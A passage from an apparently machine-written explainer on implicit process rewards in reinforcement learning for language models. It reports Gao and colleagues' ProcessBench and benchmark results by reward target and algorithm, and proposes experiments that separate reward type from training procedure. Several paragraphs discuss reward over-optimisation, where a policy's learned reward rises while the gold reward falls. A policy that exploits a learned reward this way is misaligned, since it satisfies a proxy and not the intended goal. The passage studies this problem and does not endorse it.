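Training raises this score at every $t$ if the finished solution is correct and lowers it if the solution is wrong. A correct step in a failed solution gets a negative label, but over many solutions the score comes to reflect how often similar beginnings lead to success.

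With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the new score was much better than a DPO reward at finding the first mistake in a solution, with an F1 of 39.1 compared with 27.8 on ProcessBench. F1 balances missed mistakes against false alarms. Accuracy in choosing among complete solutions improved less, from 26.3% to 28.1%. Training on complete solutions therefore seems to harm the scores of individual steps more than the ranking of finished answers.

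Gao and colleagues then combined three versions of the implicit reward with two ways of training the policy, GRPO and DistRL. DistRL also adjusts the probabilities of likely tokens that weren't sampled. The table shows average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks for the same small model.

| Training target of the implicit reward | GRPO | DistRL |
|---|---|---|
| Preference between two solutions (DPO) | 14.0% | 14.1% |
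| Correctness of the complete solution | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Eventual correctness, at every point | 16.3% | 16.7% |

GRPO rewarded only for a correct final answer reached 14.5%, so the two older rewards added little or nothing. All three rewards use the same log-ratio, and here the training target mattered more than the choice of policy algorithm. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, however, all six combinations scored between 4.5% and 4.8%. Gao and colleagues also kept updating their new reward during policy training, so these results don't show how long a policy could train on a frozen reward.

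### Experiments that would separate reward and procedure

Researchers could isolate the effect of reward type by fitting a scalar model and an implicit reward to the same preference pairs, starting from the same language model. They would freeze both, scale their rewards to the same spread within each prompt, and use the same reinforcement-learning algorithm to train two copies of a policy, one on each reward. They would then use a separate gold reward to measure the quality of both policies at each KL divergence.

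This experiment has to vary the KL penalty. With the original reference model and a penalty equivalent to the original beta, training to the optimum on the frozen implicit reward reproduces the DPO policy. Weaker penalties move the policy further from the reference model than the DPO policy. As with any other learned reward, the average frozen implicit reward minus the penalty can then rise while the gold reward falls.

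Isolating the effect of the training procedure requires the opposite design, which freezes one reward and varies how policies learn from it. One policy would train with DPO on the original responses, relabelled by that reward. A second would train with DPO on pairs of fresh responses from the current policy, and a third with PPO on fresh responses. Comparing the first two would show the effect of fresh responses, and comparing the last two the effect of the algorithm. Repeating all three with the other kind of reward would show whether these effects depend on the kind of reward.

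Existing studies cover parts of this design. Lin and colleagues ran the same DPO procedure on labels from each kind of reward, but for only two rounds and with one small model. Gao and colleagues varied both the reward and the algorithm, but all the rewards in that comparison were implicit. These studies measured how much each reward helped a policy, so they don't show which kind a policy would over-optimise sooner.
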